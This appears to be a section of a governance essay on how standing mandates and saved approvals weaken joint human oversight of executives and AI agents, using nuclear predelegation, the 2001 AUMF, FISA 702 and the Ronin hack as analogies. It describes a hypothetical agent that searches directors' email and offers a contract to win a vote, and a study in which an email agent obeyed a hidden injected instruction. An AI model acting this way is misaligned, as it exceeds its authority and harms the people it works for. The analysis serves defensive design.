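A patient person can also get around a look-back period by waiting for it to end. Some periods are much longer than the banks' single day. For example, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires American shops and other businesses that receive cash to add up related payments over 12 months. But an executive who expects to stay for ten years can easily wait 13 months between requests.

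The company can avoid this for permissions by counting every permission a person still holds, no matter when he got it. The executive's access to the most capable model would then count for as long as he had it. Copies and knowledge are harder to handle, because he keeps what he learned from a confidential file after his access ends. The company should therefore keep a permanent record of who has seen its most sensitive material.

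The company also has to work out which people are acting together. Even banks, which verify their customers' identities, find this difficult. One FinCEN ruling is about whether a bank must report cash deposits into three accounts together when one of the accounts is for a customer's wholesale food business. An executive can act through an assistant, a contractor, a subsidiary or an AI agent with its own account. The company can require everyone to name the person who will benefit and treat a false answer as misconduct. It can also make a human answerable for each AI agent, but neither measure will reveal a secret agreement between two friends in different departments.

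Finally, a register complete enough to expose a split plan is dangerous if misused. It shows who has access to what, which approvers tend to say yes, and which employees have been asking questions about the chief executive. A power-seeker could use it to choose accomplices and to keep each step just below the threshold for review. It would also gather in one place secrets that the company had protected by dividing them among its teams.

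The company can limit this by letting most approvers see only the entries linked to the request in front of them. Searching the whole register should require two people from different parts of the organisation, including at least one the chief executive can't dismiss. The system should record every search in a log the searchers can't alter. An outside body should also hold a copy of the register, because an executive who controls the only copy can delete the entries that link his requests.

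## When does a standing mandate make approval of each command pointless?

An executive who splits a plan into steps still needs someone to approve each one. He could instead ask for a standing mandate so broad that his later commands need no approval. Suppose a company's approvers agree that the chief executive may use its most capable model, without guardrails, "for any work that protects the company". He first asks it to look for weaknesses in the company's servers, then asks which directors would vote to dismiss him and what might change their minds. The software accepts both commands because the approvers have already signed the mandate.

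### The argument, and how far it holds

The case against such a mandate has three premises:

1. An approval restrains its holder only in the choices it takes away from him.
2. A broad mandate leaves him nearly all the choices that matter.
3. An AI system can carry out what he chooses without anyone else having to agree.

If all three are true, the approvers have in effect consented to whatever he decides.

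Approvers can sometimes influence choices they have left open. If the chief executive knows that they will read his questions on Wednesday and can end his access, he may not ask on Tuesday how to manipulate the directors. If he does ask, they might argue that he exceeded the mandate because manipulating directors does not protect the company. But the software could not determine that when he asked, and he would have his answer before they objected.

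The danger of a mandate depends more on the worst choice it permits than on the number of choices. A researcher who may run 200 approved tests in any order has an enormous number of choices, all harmless, while an official who may choose only who commands the drones guarding the capital could do great damage. Before signing, approvers should write down the worst command the mandate would permit and ask whether they would approve it by itself. If they would not, the mandate is too broad. They may fail to think of the worst command, so it helps to have someone outside the project look for it first.

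Whether anyone else has to agree depends on how much of the work people still do. Suppose 40 employees must help carry out a plainly improper order, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 87%. If AI agents replace all but four of them, it falls to 19%. A mandate that was fairly safe when the approvers signed it can therefore become dangerous even if its wording stays the same. Some obstacles may remain, such as a bank that holds a large payment or a separate gate on the model's weights. A model with guardrails might also refuse, but this executive's model has none.

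Even when approvers grant the broadest mandate, they still make one real decision, about whom to trust with it. That decision has some value if they know the person well, but much less if the mandate belongs to the person's office and passes to a successor they have never met.

### Too broad, too long, or a goal for an agent

The chief executive's mandate is too broad from its first day, so an end date would not have prevented Tuesday's question. Other mandates start with a sensible scope and become dangerous because nobody ends them.

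In March 2022, thieves stole roughly $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network built for the video game Axie Infinity. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. Sky Mavis, the game's developer, ran four of them. The Axie DAO, an organisation of players and investors, ran another, and in November 2021 it had let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When the thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems, they got its four signatures and used the old permission to obtain the fifth.

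The rule still required five of nine signatures, but the thieves could get all five by breaking into one company. If the permission had expired when the arrangement did, they would have had only four.

A goal that someone hands to an AI agent can be a broad mandate even if it is a single command that lasts one day. Suppose two people approve the chief executive's use of an agent to prepare for a shareholder vote on May 12. The agent can read company email, write to outsiders and sign small contracts. He types "get the vote passed". The agent might:

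- list the shareholders and send them the published accounts;
- search the directors' email for anything that would embarrass the plan's opponents;
- offer a $40,000 consulting contract to a firm that advises a large shareholder.

He did not ask for the last two steps and may not know about them. The contract is below the company's limit for a second signature, so no gate stops it. If a second person had approved the exact words "get the vote passed", they would have left every important decision to the agent.

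Joint approval here has to cover the goal and its limits. The approvers could agree that the agent may explain the proposal to registered shareholders until May 12, using only published documents, and that it may not contact anyone else, offer anyone money or read directors' email. Software can enforce most of this by withholding access to the mailboxes and the contract system. The agent still chooses its own wording and timing, because that discretion is the reason for using an agent. If the chief executive changes the goal halfway through, he needs a new approval, just as an engineer needs one after editing a script her colleagues have signed.

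### Advance authority to use nuclear weapons

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that the US Defense Department reaffirmed in November 2024 that only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. But during the Cold War, presidents secretly gave senior commanders advance authority to order their use, in case an attack killed the president or left him unreachable.

President Eisenhower approved guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. The version for Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, survives in part in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. A commander could act only when there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or someone acting for him, and only until the commander could reach one of them. President Johnson approved updated instructions in March 1964.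 Six months later, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, by Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, summarised the four emergencies they covered.

| Emergency | What the commander could attack | Did he have to try to reach the president first? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | Military targets in the air | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
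| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets at sea | Not if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | The Soviet Union | Yes, he had to make every effort |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Yes, as far as he could without losing his command |

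Commanders therefore had the most freedom where a mistake would kill the fewest civilians. Eisenhower also worked to keep the authority from spreading. Burr (2001) describes a 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower objected that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each to certify that he had shown them to nobody. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, Eisenhower also did not want these commanders to pass the authority down without his specific approval.

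The mandate was still broader than it looked, because the 1959 instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led forces had overrun the Americans in West Germany using only conventional weapons, the US commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

By 1968 the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and no matter which country was responsible, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). Bundy's summary for Johnson had mentioned retaliation only against the Soviet Union, so a president who relied on it might not have known what he had authorized.

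Johnson changed the orders in October 1968 to allow a limited response against the country that attacked and a conventional reply to a conventional attack. His adviser Walt Rostow called the old plan "dangerous," according to the meeting record that the National Security Archive published.

Few outsiders could have objected earlier, because most did not know the mandate existed. In September 1964 Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons, although Bundy considered this inaccurate. As of 2012, the government had not revealed whether any advance authority still existed.

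These instructions are an imperfect comparison because one president delegated his own power and didn't need a second person's consent. Nobody ever used the authority, so nobody knows whether its limits would have held in a war. But the instructions do show that a mandate can apply only under strict conditions and still permit a catastrophic response once they are met.

### The law that followed September 11

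Three days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force by 420 votes to 1 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate. It let the president use force against "those nations, organizations, or persons he determines" had planned, committed or aided the attacks (quoted in Americans for Propriety's *AUMF repeal*, 2025). The president, who holds the mandate, therefore also decides whom it covers.

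Two members of Congress, Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie, say the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) is the only such authorization in American history with no named enemy, area, duration or list of operations (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, *Jayapal, Massie Lead Bipartisan Effort to Repeal 2001 AUMF, End Forever Wars*, 2025). It did have a purpose, preventing further terrorism against the United States, but almost any operation against a violent group could be described as serving it.

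Presidents first used the law to invade Afghanistan. By 2021 they had cited it for actions in at least 22 countries, according to a Brown University study described in *Looking Back* (Bomboy, 2026). They have since cited it for strikes on the Islamic State in Nigeria. The Islamic State did not exist under that name in 2001, but the government argues that the law covers it because it grew out of al-Qaida's branch in Iraq.

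The Supreme Court narrowed what presidents could do under the law. In 2004 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in the leading opinion in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* that Congress had authorized the detention of enemy fighters, but not indefinite detention for interrogation. Two years later the court held that the law did not authorize the military tribunals set up at Guantanamo Bay. Both rulings show that someone other than a mandate's holder can decide what it permits. But they came years after the detentions began, and review that slow would be much too late for an AI agent that finishes its work in an afternoon.

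The 2001 law was still in force on September 10, 2026. In December 2025 Congress repealed the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 authorization for the Iraq War. These were the first war authorizations it had withdrawn since 1971, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). That month Jayapal, Massie and four colleagues introduced the *Sunset for the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force Act* (2025), which would repeal the 2001 law, but Bomboy reports that it has not progressed through the House.

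Withdrawing the mandate can be harder than granting it. A president who wants to keep it can veto a repeal, and Congress then needs two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block the override.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorization to stop within 60 days unless Congress permits him to continue. Under the 2001 law, by contrast, the fighting can continue if Congress does nothing. Ending the 2001 mandate would still leave the president other options. In recent operations in Iran, he has relied on his constitutional powers without citing the 2001 law.

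### Approving a surveillance programme once a year

American surveillance law requires individual approval for some targets and allows a yearly mandate for others. Under the traditional procedure in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), a judge must find probable cause that a particular target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, covers foreigners outside the United States. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence jointly certify categories of intelligence to collect, normally for up to a year. A court reviews the certifications and the rules for choosing targets and handling the data. Analysts choose the targets without asking a judge about each one.

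The government reported roughly 269,000 targets in 2023. Judges could hardly have examined each one as the traditional procedure requires, which is a serious argument for the yearly approval. The court can also refuse to approve inadequate rules, so it does more than sign a general permission.

A court that approves only the rules cannot stop a bad decision made under good ones, because it learns of the decision afterwards, if at all. A court opinion that the government released in 2023 described improper FBI searches of data collected under section 702, including one that used the names of more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. When Congress extended section 702 for two years in April 2024, it kept the standing mandate for most of the work but required senior approval for the most politically sensitive searches.

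### How AI agents accumulate permissions

People who use AI agents often create standing mandates without meaning to. An agent asks whether it may run a command, the user agrees, and the software saves the answer for next time. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far these saved answers spread in four coding agents.

They built a history of harmless tasks for each agent and saved the approvals those tasks would produce. They then took actions from other tasks and counted how many that would originally have needed approval could now go ahead without it.

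| Agent | What a saved approval covers | Share of later actions that no longer needed approval |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% after one task |
| Gemini CLI | Any command that runs the same program | 12% after one task, 44% after two, 84% after 64 |
| Codex | Commands that begin with the same words | 12% after 64 tasks |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% after 64 tasks |

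A Goose user who approved one ordinary task had, in effect, given a mandate for all the later actions in the test. How broadly each approval applied mattered more than how many the user gave. The percentages would differ in other work, since they depend on how much later tasks resemble earlier ones. Even under the exact rule, someone can change a file that the command runs, as described earlier.

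Removing each permission after its last use would prevent this accumulation. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 12 simulated workflows of four to seven steps. When the agent received permissions as it needed them but kept them until the end, it finished with an average of 5.5 that it no longer needed, compared with none when each permission expired after its step.

In a small live test, an email agent running on the model Qwen2 7B read a hidden instruction to send a second message to an outsider. It sent the message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It completed its legitimate work every time.

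The result is less encouraging for practice than it sounds, because the researchers told the software exactly which permission each step required, and no real company knows this for unfamiliar work. If the software guesses wrong, it will either stop useful work or leave a dangerous permission in place.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found many methods for granting and checking permissions but almost none for revoking them or letting them expire.

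### When people ask to decide later

The experiment by Yan mentioned earlier complicates the idea that standing rules fail because they let actions through unseen. In it, 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, though they were not necessarily harmful. They included reading bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

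One group of 34 approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 decided only the actions that an AI reviewer sent them. The remaining 35 wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the AI reviewer and 39.6% for those with standing rules. After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

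But few of the rules gave approval in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them when the action came up.

| Standing rule | Overreach actions it covered | Carried out | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had therefore approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, and only 15 ran automatically. People who wrote rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. The experiment does not show why, but perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. Nearly half of them also approved at least one kind of action they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

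This is weak evidence that standing mandates are safe. There were only ten "allow" rules, and every overreach action they covered went ahead. It is better evidence that replacing a mandate with case-by-case requests may achieve little if the person asked usually agrees. Only "never" rules reliably stopped overreach, but they also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

The participants supervised their own assistant in a simulation, with nothing at stake and no second approver. Recruitment was also not fully random, because Yan added people to the standing-rules group later, although the result was similar without them. Two colleagues deciding whether an executive may use a dangerous model would probably be more careful. They would still benefit from settling the worst cases in advance, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

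### Why grant mandates at all?

Some decisions cannot wait for two people to approve them. Suppose a thief is copying a 1,000-gigabyte model at one gigabyte a second. If two approvers need ten minutes to agree to cut the connection, the thief will have copied 600 gigabytes by then. A defensive system should have advance authority to cut the connection immediately.

In an emergency the approvers may also be unreachable, which was the reason for the nuclear instructions. If a company makes no arrangements for this, its staff will probably improvise, with fewer limits than a written mandate would have set. And there may be too many decisions, as section 702 shows. If approvers have half a minute for each, a carefully written yearly mandate may control more than their signatures would.

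Approvers can also write a mandate months ahead, with time to consult lawyers and people who disagree, and publish it so that outsiders can see what its holder may do. They can do neither when the chief executive calls at midnight asking them to approve a single command.

These are good reasons for mandates to stop an attack, restrict a system or repeat a low-risk task, but much weaker reasons for letting one person start using new powers.

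### Six remedies and what gets past them

**The mandate's purpose should be narrow.** "Find security flaws in the payroll system before June 30" leaves the holder far less room than "protect the company". Since software cannot reliably check a purpose, the wording should name systems, people and actions where possible. Someone other than the holder should decide doubtful cases before the holder acts. Otherwise the holder will stretch the purpose to cover what he wants, as presidents could under the 2001 law.

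A mandate should have **an end date**, so that it lapses if the approvers forget about it or choose not to renew it. Its length should match the job. If a security test takes two weeks and the mandate lasts a year, the tester has 50 weeks of unneeded access. But very short mandates again leave approvers with too many requests, because 200 mandates that expire monthly require up to 2,400 renewals a year. Approvers will then renew them by habit unless they see what the holder did and why the holder still needs access. An end date doesn't prevent harm before that date, and it doesn't remove copies or knowledge the holder already has.

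**A limit on money, computing power or force** caps the loss even if the approvers misjudge the holder. It fails if he can hold ten mandates and use each one up to its limit, so the cumulative limits described earlier must apply to his total use across all of them. A limit on these resources also does little against requests like the one about the directors, which take almost none of them to answer.

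Any one approver should be able to end a mandate, even though granting it should require several. Suppose each of five approvers independently has a 30% chance of noticing misuse and acting on it. If any one of them can end the mandate, the chance that someone does is 83%. If three must agree, it is 16%.

If any one approver can suspend the mandate, a mistaken, bribed or frightened approver can stop legitimate work. The company can reduce the damage by requiring ordinary joint approval for everything under the mandate until the approvers reinstate it. For a system that defends a country or a power grid, the approvers should agree beforehand on a smaller mandate that stays in force during a suspension, because an enemy could otherwise win by corrupting one of them.

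Withdrawing a mandate also has to remove the permission from every program that holds it, including helpers the agent has started, and cancel any keys the agent has saved. For withdrawal to work, the approvers must be able to see how the holder is using the mandate, and the holder must not be able to dismiss them for ending it.

Some actions should always need their own approval, even under a standing mandate. For an AI company, these should include copying weights out of the secure network, removing a model's guardrails, switching off the logs, and changing the gate. For a government, they should include using autonomous weapons at home. The nuclear instructions had a similar exclusion, under which an assault on American forces abroad did not by itself permit an attack on Soviet territory.

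The list should also bar the holder from extending his mandate or passing it on. Eisenhower worried that commanders would pass theirs on, and this is much easier for an agent that can start a hundred helpers. The list won't cover anything its writers did not foresee, including harmful combinations of permitted acts. A holder may also try to rename a forbidden act, so the tools should block the act whatever he calls it.

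**Emergency access with prompt joint review.** In an unforeseen emergency, one person may need to act before anyone can approve. The system can let her in, alert every approver immediately, and end her access after an hour unless they extend it. Within a day, the people who would normally have decided, excluding her, should review what she did.

This deters an engineer who expects to keep working at the company. It offers little protection against someone who could gain control of the reviewers within that hour, or who created the emergency. Emergency access should therefore exclude the acts that no mandate can cover, apart from steps that only stop or restrict a system. The company should also count how often people use emergency access. If they use it every week, either the normal gate is too slow or somebody has found a way around it.
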